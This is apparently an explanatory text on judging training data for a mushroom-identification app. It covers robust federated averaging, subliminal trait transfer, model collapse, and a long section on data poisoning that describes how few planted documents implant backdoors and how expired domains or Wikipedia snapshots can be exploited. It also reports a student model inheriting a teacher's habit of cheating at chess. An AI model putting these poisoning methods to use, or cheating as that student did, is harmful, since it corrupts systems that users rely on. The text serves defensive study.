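| Answers used as training examples | The wording of every answer | Tendencies of the peer that the wording does not reveal |
| Text on the web | The wording | Whether an AI system wrote it, and which one |

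Shared photographs need no new methods, because the app can check a phone's captions the same way it checks the image site's. Updates, answers and web text are harder to check.

### Averaging model updates

*Federated learning* trains one shared model on many devices without collecting their data. A server sends the current weights to the phones. Each phone trains on its own user's photographs and sends back an *update*, a list with one proposed change for every weight. The server averages the updates, applies the result and starts again. Because the photographs stay on the phones, nobody at the server can check their captions for errors.

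A plain average fails if even one phone misbehaves. Suppose nine phones propose changes to a certain weight that average +0.1. The owner of a tenth phone can make the overall average −1 by sending −10.9. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that every fixed weighted sum of the updates has this weakness. Researchers call a peer that may send anything *Byzantine*. The term covers attackers and crashed phones, and Blanchard and colleagues also mention biases in how the data are spread over the machines.

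Three common replacements for the average can be compared on seven phones, two of them faulty. Each phone sends a proposed change to the weight that controls how strongly a white cap counts towards "edible". The five working phones send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which average 1.02, and both faulty phones send −10.

| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Adds all seven and divides by seven | −2.1 |
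| Median | Takes the middle value | 0.9 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the two highest and two lowest, averages the rest | 0.87 |
| Krum | Takes the update closest to its neighbours | 0.9 |

The server applies the median and the trimmed mean to each weight separately, while Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates. If there are n phones and up to f may be bad, the server measures the distance from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, adds up the squares of those distances and picks the update with the lowest total. In this example, each update has three such neighbours. For the update of 0.9, they are 1.0, 0.7 and 1.1, so its total is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04, or 0.09. Each faulty update is identical to one other, but its other two neighbours are more than 10 away, so its total is over 230.

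The proof that Krum works requires more than 2f + 2 phones, where f is the number of bad ones. Each update is then scored against more neighbours than there are bad phones, so a bad update cannot score well by being close only to other bad updates. Krum also leaves distant updates out of each score. If the server picked the update closest to all the others, one bad phone could send an enormous value that shifted the centre, and a second could send an update at the new centre and be chosen.

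Krum keeps only one phone's update. MultiKrum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, and engineers often prefer it because it performs better. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

Even the best rule pays a price for bad peers. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, show that for a standard class of learning problems no method can get the error below roughly

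α/√n + 1/√(n × m)

where n now stands for the number of photographs per phone, m for the number of phones and α for the share of bad ones. The trimmed mean comes close to this limit. With 100 photographs on each of 200 phones, the second term is 0.007, and 10 percent bad phones add 0.010. A hundred times as many phones would cut the second term to 0.0007 and leave the 0.010 as it was.

### An honest phone that looks like an attacker

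Now suppose that the two phones that sent −10 work perfectly. Their owners live in Yunnan and keep finding a deadly white species, while the other five owners live in Bavaria, where most of the white mushrooms they photograph are edible. The server receives the same seven numbers as before, so all three rules give the same results, and the shared model learns that a white cap suggests an edible mushroom. No rule that uses only the numbers could do better, because they would be the same if the two phones belonged to attackers.

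The guarantees don't cover this case, because Blanchard and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both assume that all honest phones draw their data from the same distribution. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) calls the resulting loss of accuracy the "robustness tax" and points out that Krum discards a fixed number of phones whether or not any are malicious. According to *SpectralKrum* (2025), if honest phones form several groups, the *geometric median*, which treats each update as a single point in space, can land on a compromise that suits none of them. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) describes simple attacks that use the differences between honest phones as cover to defeat Krum and both kinds of median.

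One repair, which *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proposes, is to average similar updates before applying the rule. The method replaces each update with the mean of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself. In the example, the five Bavarian updates all become 1.02 and the two from Yunnan become −3.5, so the median is exactly the Bavarian average. This protects honest phones whose updates are merely scattered, but the majority still outvotes the smaller region.

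Differences between clients' data can reduce a model's accuracy. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) tested a method that learns how much weight to give each client, using pictures in 100 classes divided among 200 clients. When the clients' data differed a lot, accuracy was 32 percent with a tenth of the clients malicious and 21 percent with four tenths malicious. When the data differed less, the method still reached about 40 percent under two kinds of attack with four tenths malicious.

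*Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) describes a different design that doesn't force clients to agree. They share only the part of the model that converts inputs into useful features, and each keeps its own final step. Phones in Yunnan could then interpret a white cap differently from phones elsewhere, while all the phones helped train the model to recognise one.

The server can also check updates against a reference set. *Spectral Sentinel* (2025) describes FLTrust as relying on a small trusted dataset. FLTrust compares each phone's update with one that the server computes from its own data, and ignores updates that point the opposite way. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) groups the updates by their loss on trusted data. This method needs only an honest server and one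 honest client, whereas Krum and the median need an honest majority. But if all 200 of the mycologist's photographs come from Bavaria, both methods will reject the phones in Yunnan again. Having the mycologist identify 50 photographs from Yunnan would cost €250 and let the server test those phones' updates fairly.

### Contribution scores and track records

A server can score each phone's contribution instead of only accepting or rejecting its update. The simplest score is the change in accuracy on the reference set when the server leaves that phone's update out. Data Shapley gives fairer scores when phones duplicate each other's contributions, but it needs much more computation. Other methods need no reference set. *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026) describes two that use the phones' own losses. FedASL gives more weight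 to phones whose loss is near the median, and FedNolowe gives more weight to phones with a low loss. Both assume that most phones are reliable, and both will give less weight to a reliable phone whose user finds difficult species, because its loss will be high.

A learner that has scored a peer over many rounds can use that record to judge answers it can't check. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave a model a question, two peers' answers and a history of five earlier rounds in which one peer had always been right and the other always wrong. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, a model with 3 billion weights scored 86.5 percent on mathematics problems when it could read the peers' reasoning, compared with 64.9 percent for a model trained to work alone.

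The researchers then swapped the peers' roles for the final question only, so that the one with the good record was wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, but the tested model's score fell only to 81.1 percent. It had learned to judge the current answers and mostly ignored the history. When both peers were wrong, its score fell to 48.7 percent.

Zhou and colleagues therefore split the task. The model first sees only the history and names the more reliable peer, then sees the new question and the peers' answers. When trained with a reward for naming the right peer, the same small model answered every test question correctly in mathematics and programming. Larger models improved without any training. In a harder test, one of four peers was honest and the other three gave subtly altered reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash's score on broad exam questions rose from 84.4 to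 97.8 percent when it could see only the peers' answers. That test had only 90 questions, and the honest peer was always right, so a peer's record was far more informative than it would be among real phones.

Under the two-step method, swapping the roles cut the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash by more than 40 percent. So the method makes the model use the record, which means a peer that behaves well for a long time and then fails will mislead the model. A learner can limit the damage by giving recent answers more weight. For example, a peer that answered 95 of 100 questions correctly and then got ten in a row wrong still has an overall accuracy of 86 percent, but only about 50 percent over its last 20 answers.

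*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) used less extreme records. Six language models were given a log in which one villager had forecast the river level correctly in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10 of 20. The models rated the better forecaster's new forecasts 15.5 to 41.1 points higher out of 100, where taking the records at face value would give a gap of 40. Five of the six also rated the better forecaster higher on hidden natural causes, such as whether goat pens had caused a fever, but hardly any higher on spirits. It seems sensible not to extend the record to spirits, but skill at forecasting river levels is not much evidence of knowledge about fevers either. A mushroom app would do better to keep a separate record for each region and group of species.

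### A trait that passes through unrelated answers

Reading a peer's answers before training on them may not be enough to make them safe, even though answers are easier to inspect than model updates. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model, the *teacher*, that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers in the requested format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the *student*, on the remaining lists without mentioning owls. The student named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60 percent of answers, compared with 12 percent before fine-tuning.

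In another experiment, a teacher that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code passed harmful traits to its student. The researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the student's training data, but the student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10 percent of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students of harmless teachers. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

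Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about a single small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) restates the theorem in a form that a model with two weights can illustrate. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and learning to love owls changes the teacher's weights by (3, −1). Suppose also that the student copies an output equal to the sum of the two weights, such as the tendency to write a certain number. The teacher's output has risen by 3 − 1 = 2. To raise its own output, the student increases both weights equally, in proportion to (2, 2). Multiplying the two changes entry by entry and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + (−1) × 2 = 4. This is positive, so the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction.

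In general, with a shared starting point, the result is the square of the change in the teacher's output (here 2²), or a sum of such squares, so it can't be negative. The teacher moved in the direction that strengthened its trait, so a step partly in that direction strengthens the trait in the student. If the student had started elsewhere and its output were the second weight minus the first, the same correction would move it by (−2, 2), and the result would be −8.

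The theorem does not give the size of the effect, and it does not guarantee any effect if the copied output does not reflect the teacher's change. It also covers only the first step, because the two models no longer share the same weights after that. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests the effect over a whole training run. The student learned only from three outputs unrelated to digits, on images of random noise, yet it recognised 55 percent of handwritten digits, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Its updates pointed slightly in the teacher's direction on 78 percent of steps. When the researchers removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10 percent, although the student copied the three outputs as well as before.

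The owl experiment differs from the theorem in a second way, because it changed only the teacher's instructions and not its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that such an instruction acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers, a *steering vector*, to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. Resetting the student's activity along that vector removed more than half of the acquired trait. Different models represent concepts differently, which would explain why a trait rarely passes from one model to another.

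Training choices unrelated to the data affect how strongly a trait passes from teacher to student. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, fine-tuned students on the same 25,800 number lists from a teacher that had been told to love cats. A student whose weights could all change named the cat as its favourite animal 3 percent of the time. A student that could change only through the smallest possible add-on, a common way to save memory, did so 87 percent of the time. With 500,000 lists, both kinds of student picked up the preference. Penalties that keep a model close to its starting point also made the transfer stronger, though they might seem a natural safeguard.

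A student model can also pick up the subject of its teacher's preference without picking up whether the teacher likes or dislikes it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some students on numbers from a teacher that had been told to hate cats. These students named the cat as an animal they loved in 39 percent of answers, compared with 42 percent for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8 percent for the original model. For the colour crimson, however, students did pick up the teacher's attitude, so the result varies with the subject.

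The most relevant test for the mushroom app used ordinary answers. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in a text, had it answer general instructions, and removed everything about counting or spelling. Fine-tuning a student on the remaining 11,000 answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3 to 59.8 percent in the best set-up and to 44.1 percent in a more usual one. A student trained on the original model's answers did not improve. In a separate experiment, training a student on numbers from a teacher that cheated at a chess game raised the share of games in which the student tried to cheat from 10.9 to 58.3 percent.

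The language models on the 200 phones share a starting point, so they meet the main condition for this kind of transfer. If one phone's model had learned to recommend the garlic test, its answers about hiking boots might pass on some of that tendency, though these experiments transferred preferences, skills and habits rather than false facts. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that transfer usually takes tens of thousands of examples, so a few borrowed answers are unlikely to matter.

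Reading the examples more carefully is a weak defence, at least for numbers. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that Cloud and colleagues could not find the trait in the data using another language model as judge, and that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. Some transfer occurs between different models when the teacher writes ordinary prose, but Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often spot faint traces of the preference in that prose. The app's builders could take answers from a model with a different origin, or have such a model rewrite them. They could also inspect the student afterwards, as Amjith and colleagues did when they identified the trait of nearly every student by translating the changes in its weights into words.

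### The argument for model collapse

Text on the web reaches learners that never chose the system that wrote it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, argue that this could ruin later models. Their argument needs four premises:

1. AI systems publish a large share of new text.
2. Developers cannot reliably remove that text from their training data.
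3. Every model reproduces its training data imperfectly and tends to lose what is rare.
4. Each new model learns mainly from the output of earlier ones, so the losses add up.

Sampling alone can eliminate rare material. Suppose 2 of 10,000 mushroom pages warn about a rare deadly species. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 10,000 new pages, the next model trains only on those pages, and the process repeats. The chance that no page mentions the species is 14 percent after one generation, 54 percent after five and 71 percent after ten. Once the warning disappears, it cannot come back. Real models also add errors, because they can't represent every pattern and training doesn't find the best weights.

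Shumailov and colleagues tested the argument on a language model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept 10 percent of the original text in every round, the damage was minor.

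That last result points to the main objection, which is that AI-written text joins the human text on the web and does not replace it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares the two cases. Suppose a model learns a single number, such as the average cap width of a species, and each generation adds a sampling error with variance v. If each dataset replaces the last, the variances add up to 10v after ten generations. If the datasets accumulate, the tenth is a tenth of the total and moves the average by a tenth of its own error, which adds v/100. The sum v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) stays below 1.65v, however many generations follow. The paper also proves the same bound for a simple class of models. In its experiments with text, images and molecules, errors grew under replacement and stayed roughly level under accumulation.

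Two papers answer this objection. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) considers AI-written data with systematic errors, which don't average out. If 1 percent of the data put the cap width 2 centimetres too high, the average is off by 0.02 centimetres however much data the model sees. The paper proves, for a simplified learner, that even one such example in a thousand can stop further data from improving the result. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) points out that limited computation prevents developers from training on all the accumulated data. When each generation trained on a fixed-size sample, performance declined, but slowly.

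Sudden collapse therefore looks unlikely as long as developers keep their older text. Developers also choose what to train on, and AI-written text can be good material. The trusted set that worked best for Li and colleagues consisted largely of AI-written instructions and answers. But older text doesn't contain new facts. If toxicologists discover a poison next year, the app can learn about it only from pages written after the discovery, and many of those may be AI-written.

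### How much new text AI systems write

Estimates of how much web text is AI-written depend heavily on the definition. The marketing firm Graphite (2025), in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, ran a detector on 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl and counted an article as AI-written if the detector attributed more than half of it to AI. The share among new articles reached about half in November 2024 and then stopped growing. The software company Ahrefs (2025) checked 900,000 pages that were new in April 2025 and found some AI-written content in 74 percent, but only 2.5 percent were entirely AI-written. Most pages were a mixture, so labeling each page as either AI or human works poorly. Both companies sell services connected with search engines, and it is hard to tell from their figures how much AI-written text survives the filters that developers use.

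Each estimate also depends on the accuracy of its detector. Graphite's detector wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-written and missed 0.6 percent of articles that Graphite generated with GPT-4o. If those rates held everywhere, a measured AI share of 50 percent would mean a true share of (50 − 4.2)/(99.4 − 4.2), or 48 percent. But if the detector missed a fifth of text from other models, or of text that people had edited, the true share would be 60 percent.

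Independent tests of AI-text detectors give mixed results. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that commercial detectors did better than a free one. The best, Pangram, had error rates near zero, even on short passages and text reworded by a tool to avoid detection. Earlier detectors were much worse for some writers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61 percent of the essays as AI-written. A filter with that fault would remove many of the forum's honest posts. Even a perfect detector would keep a human's recommendation of the garlic test and delete an AI-written page that correctly refuted it.

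## Information planted to mislead

The mycologist checks a random sample of captions because it should contain honest mistakes at about the same rate as the whole image site. Someone who wants the app to call a deadly species safe has no reason to spread false captions evenly across the site. Suppose the site has 12 correctly captioned photographs of a rare deadly mushroom, and this person uploads 20 more captioned "edible". The site's share of wrong captions rises only from 18 to 18.2 percent, and a random sample of 200 has a 67 percent chance of missing all 20. But 20 of the 32 photographs of that species are now captioned "edible", so the classifier learns to label it edible.

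Errors fall where they may, while a deceiver considers how the learner will judge an item and then decides what to plant. Researchers call this *poisoning* the data. It undermines assumptions behind most of the assessments the app has used so far:

| Assessment | Assumption | How deception breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to trusted text | Bad pages look different from good ones | A false page can copy a good page's style, as the Wikipedia-style rewriting showed |
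| Averaging over many labels | Errors partly cancel out | Planted errors all push the same way |
| Track record | Past accuracy predicts future accuracy | A source can be right about everything except one question |
| Agreement | Sources judge separately | One person can run many sites |
| Tests of the trained model | The test covers what matters | The harm may appear only on questions that nobody tests |

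### A few hundred documents

Developers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make very large models hard to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents meant to teach it a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that made it write gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase, the *trigger*. They then measured how unpredictable each model's text became after the trigger.

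The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean examples in fine-tuning from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of planted examples.

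A plausible reason is that clean text never contains the trigger, so nothing in it counteracts the planted behaviour. A false claim about death caps, however, competes with every page that gets them right. The figure of 250 therefore applies to behaviour tied to a rare phrase, and is not an estimate of how many pages it would take to change a model's answer about a well-known fact.

The result still means that builders should judge a filter by how many planted documents get through, rather than by the percentage it removes. If someone has planted 25,000 documents, a filter that removes 99 percent of them leaves 250, which was enough for every model in the experiment. To leave fewer than 100, it would have to remove more than 99.6 percent. If someone has planted only 500, removing 90 percent leaves 50, which would probably be harmless. Builders can't work out how many get through from the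 removal rate unless they know how many were planted.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a product. In a related experiment, where a trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a backdoor planted during pretraining survived all the later stages of training, on clean data, in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. However, the planted text made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, over 600 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest model. A lasting backdoor from a few hundred documents is therefore plausible, but neither experiment demonstrates one.

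### When clean data dilute planted data

Poisoning can also make a model worse in general, without any trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage approximately followed a power law:

damage = C × εᵃ

C is a constant, and the exponent a varied with the model's size and training time. The exponent determines how much a filter helps. If the filter removes 99 percent of the corrupted text, the remaining damage is 0.01 percent of the original when a is 2, 1 percent when a is 1, and 10 percent when a is 0.5.

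Halder and colleagues prove that if training responds smoothly to small amounts of corruption, the added loss should grow as the square of the corruption, an exponent of 2. The loss is almost flat near the best weights, so a small change in the weights raises it only by about the square of that change. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which means that something in training is not smooth. Halder and colleagues attribute this to models learning much of what they know from rare examples with a strong influence. A strict limit on how much any one example can change the model makes it lose some of what it would learn from those rare examples, while a loose limit lets planted examples influence it.

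The paper's exact solution for a simplified learner, which assumes the learner uses the best possible limit, gives two different laws. Clean examples of a feature dilute the planted ones when they are plentiful, but a single planted example can outweigh them when they are few. For one typical setting of the model, the exponent is 1 in the plentiful case and 0.5 in the scarce case. The mushroom app would face both cases, because one false caption among 1,000 photographs of a fly agaric raises the share of wrong captions by only a tenth of a percentage point, while one beside a single correct photograph of a rare species makes half the captions wrong.

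By the power law, adding clean text lowers ε and so reduces the damage, whereas it made no difference in the backdoor experiments of Souly and colleagues. The two results need not conflict, because Halder and colleagues measure general quality, use larger shares of bad text and do not test triggers. The two papers overlap where clean text on a subject is scarce. Clean data protect a learner only on questions that the data address, so an extra billion pages about other subjects would not help it with the rare mushroom. The exact results hold for the simplified learner, and applying them to language models requires assumptions that Halder and colleagues leave for future work.

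### Pages that change after the assessment

A web page can change after somebody has assessed it. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that the images may have changed by then, for instance because a domain registration has lapsed and somebody else has taken it over. They estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million. In a simulation on their own machines, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025 percent) made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60 percent of the time.

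Wikipedia's editors reverse most vandalism quickly, but the snapshots that developers train on keep whatever an article said at the moment of copying, including false edits that were online only briefly. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a deceiver could get false edits into 6.5 percent of English articles in a snapshot, and a median of 8.2 percent in other languages. They expect the real figures to be lower because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusers.

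They also looked for signs that anyone had done this to image collections. In one set of 3.3 million pictures, they found one website that had changed both owner and images, and its new owner was serving adverts. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M either.

**Fingerprints.** The most direct defence is a cryptographic *hash*, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if any part of the file does. The people who assess a collection publish a hash for each item, and the downloader discards every file that doesn't match. This reliably detects replaced files, but it also rejects harmless changes, such as a site resizing its pictures. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded 62 percent of the available images. More tolerant fingerprints ignore small changes,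 but someone can alter an image without changing its fingerprint.

Six of the collections that Carlini and colleagues examined now publish hashes, but some released after the paper first appeared do not. The mushroom app's builders can more easily store the mycologist's 200 photographs themselves. Owners of billion-image collections often can't do this because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. Hashes also can't reveal that an item was already false when somebody assessed it, so the 20 false captions would pass.

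Waiting helps with pages that many people edit. Of the edits that English Wikipedia editors eventually reverse, they undo about half within five minutes and about 90 percent within a day. Holding a snapshot for a day and then applying trusted editors' corrections would therefore leave about a fifth as much vandalism, though the copy would be slightly older. Waiting helps least with articles that few people watch.

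A *provenance* record lists where an item came from, when it was collected and what happened to it afterwards. It would show that a website changed hands between two visits, so the app could stop relying on the site's earlier track record. If the builders discovered that a source was dishonest, they could also use these records to find everything that came from it, although any effect it had already had on the weights would be hard to remove.

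Carlini and colleagues suggest making the record public so that every user can confirm that they received the same collection. That would expose a maintainer who gave some users a different version. But someone has to keep the record, and most web pages come with no trustworthy history. Even an accurate record doesn't show whether a page's content is true.

### The Pravda dispute

The clearest suspected case of poisoning outside a laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a report for the ratings company NewsGuard, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) say the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and aims to influence chatbots rather than human readers. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false stories the network had spread. According to The Decoder, the test covered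 15 stories, and the chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5 percent of answers, debunked it in 48.2 percent and gave no clear answer in 18.2 percent.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its rules for classifying answers, that it chose obscure questions, and that it counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each question four times from each of two countries, for a total of 416 answers. Only 5 percent of the answers supported a false claim, and 8 percent linked to a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim.

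Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links in chatbots' answers to *data voids*, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover, so that a chatbot searching the web finds little except unreliable ones. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, 14 came from NewsGuard's questions and 20 from questions that closely matched obscure Pravda stories. The researchers argue that if the network had successfully manipulated chatbots, the links should have appeared with broad questions too.

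That inference is weak, because a network that deliberately filled obscure subjects with its own stories would produce the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids on purpose, and Lawfare describes propaganda that exploits them. The 416 answers also come from only 13 questions asked on a single day, so the 5 percent depends heavily on which questions the researchers picked, as does NewsGuard's 33 percent. The reply makes it doubtful that ordinary users often meet these claims, but it doesn't show that the network had no effect where it had little competition.

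Both audits tested chatbots that can search the web, so their results don't distinguish what a model learned in training from what it had just looked up. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) tried to examine training directly. It found that Common Crawl held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Most of these pages are too recent for the model it tested, Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data end in December 2023, so it used older propaganda instead. Common Crawl had archived one 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT at least 17 times, and the model, given the article's opening, completed it almost word for word. The same test recovered nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages.

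Propaganda can reach a model's weights, but being in the archive doesn't guarantee that it will. No one has tested whether Pravda's own pages have changed any model's weights. A model can also memorise an article without treating it as true, so one that can recite the garlic test may still answer that it is useless.

The network also shows the limits of agreement as a defence. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an item only if many websites carry it, which would force a deceiver to control many sites. But the Pravda network has about 150 sites, which mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). An app that counted sites could count the same claim up to 150 times. Checking for shared mistakes, as with copying between honest sources, would expose much of this, and the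 app could then count the network as one source. An operator who hides the connection and words each page differently would be harder to catch.

Requiring agreement between sources would discard planted pages, but it could also discard the only page on a rare genus, written by a specialist. As with undated pages, the app could apply the rule only to claims that a mushroom is safe, and accept a warning from a single source.

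### Testing the trained model

If planted data get past every earlier check, the builders can still test the model itself, but ordinary benchmarks are poor at detecting the poisoning. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that Alber and colleagues, in a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, using 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate. Harmful output rose by 4.8 percent, while scores on standard tests stayed the same, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports similar results for medical models fine-tuned on poisoned data.

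Backdoors are even harder to find by testing the trained model, because a test that doesn't contain the trigger will almost never set them off. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the poisoned models matched the clean model on every benchmark and showed the planted behaviour in at most 0.06 percent of answers when the trigger was absent.

Alber and colleagues therefore checked the model's answers as well as its scores. They used a *knowledge graph*, a database of relations such as which drugs treat which diseases, and flagged medical claims that the graph did not support. The check caught 91.9 percent of harmful answers, and 81.3 percent of the answers it flagged were harmful. For every 1,000 harmful answers, it would catch 919 and wrongly flag about 211 harmless ones. If harmful answers were ten times rarer and everything else stayed the same, it would catch about 92 and still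 wrongly flag 211, so most of the answers it flagged would be harmless.

A knowledge graph can also be poisoned through the papers it is built from. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, built a graph from 3.8 million medical papers and added a single fake abstract that promoted a drug for a disease. For 71.3 percent of the drug–disease pairs they tried, this moved the drug from the top 1,000 candidates for that disease into the top ten. Rare and new drugs were the easiest to promote, which is again consistent with poisoning being easier where information is scarce. A graph built from peer-reviewed articles was harder to poison than one built from preprints, and strict filtering of suspicious links reduced the effect, but GPT-4 failed to detect 78.2 percent of the fake papers.

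Planted text can do harm even if no model trains on it. The app's language model reads web pages to answer questions, and a page can contain instructions addressed to the model, an attack known as *indirect prompt injection*. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, this is often a more pressing concern than poisoned training data for systems that fetch documents. The paper recommends isolating such systems, checking the provenance of what they retrieve, testing them with deliberate misinformation, and comparing their answers with medical databases.

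Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have the advantage of moving second. The deceiver has to choose the planted items first, and the builders can then examine the data and the trained model for as long as they like. The builders can also add a check that no web page can influence. For example, the app could show "edible" only for species on a short list that the mycologist has approved by name, and answer "unknown" for any other mushroom it does not call poisonous. With 50 species on the list, the app would answer "unknown" for most of China's roughly 1,000 edible species. The photo classifier could still mistake a deadly mushroom for one of the 50, so the mycologist should leave out any species with a dangerous lookalike.

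## Whether language models act on what they know about a source

The mycologist's list of approved species controls only what the app labels "edible". The app's language model also answers questions about symptoms, lookalikes and cooking, using pages it fetches and its training text. Nobody can check all of those answers. The builders might hope the model will discount bad sources by itself, since language models rank news outlets roughly as professional raters do.

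A language model can mishandle an unreliable source in two ways. It may misjudge the source, for instance by rating a folklore site as highly as a health authority, or it may rate the site correctly and repeat its claims anyway. Better ratings would fix only the first failure. The two are easiest to tell apart when the documents are in the model's input, because researchers can then ask the model about the source and see how it uses the claim.

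### One dubious page, or two pages that disagree

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters for *The SMeL Test*, so that no model could already know the answers. A language model wrote documents about these inventions in the style of seven sources: Encyclopaedia Britannica, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site and an unattributed, conspiratorial rant. In every task, the prompt told the tested model to judge its sources and ignore untrustworthy ones.

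In one task, the model was asked a question, such as the size of an agency's budget, and the only document that answered it was untrustworthy and mixed in with 15 irrelevant pages. The right response was "I don't know". In another, a reliable and an unreliable document gave slightly different figures, and the model had to give the reliable one. In the last, it had to write a summary from two such documents without using anything from the unreliable one. The table gives the failure rates when the unreliable document was the rant and the reliable one, if there was one, was from Britannica.

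| Model | Rant alone | Rant contradicts Britannica | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 33% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 11% | 21% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 3% | 27% |
| o3 | 100% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47% | 3% | 8% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose Britannica's figure over the rant's, so it could tell the two sources apart. But when only the rant contained an answer, o3 repeated that answer every time. The models used what they knew about sources to choose between two answers, but seldom to withhold one. In one summary task, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is "not a factual source", but still included in its summary a grant programme that only the fan fiction mentioned.

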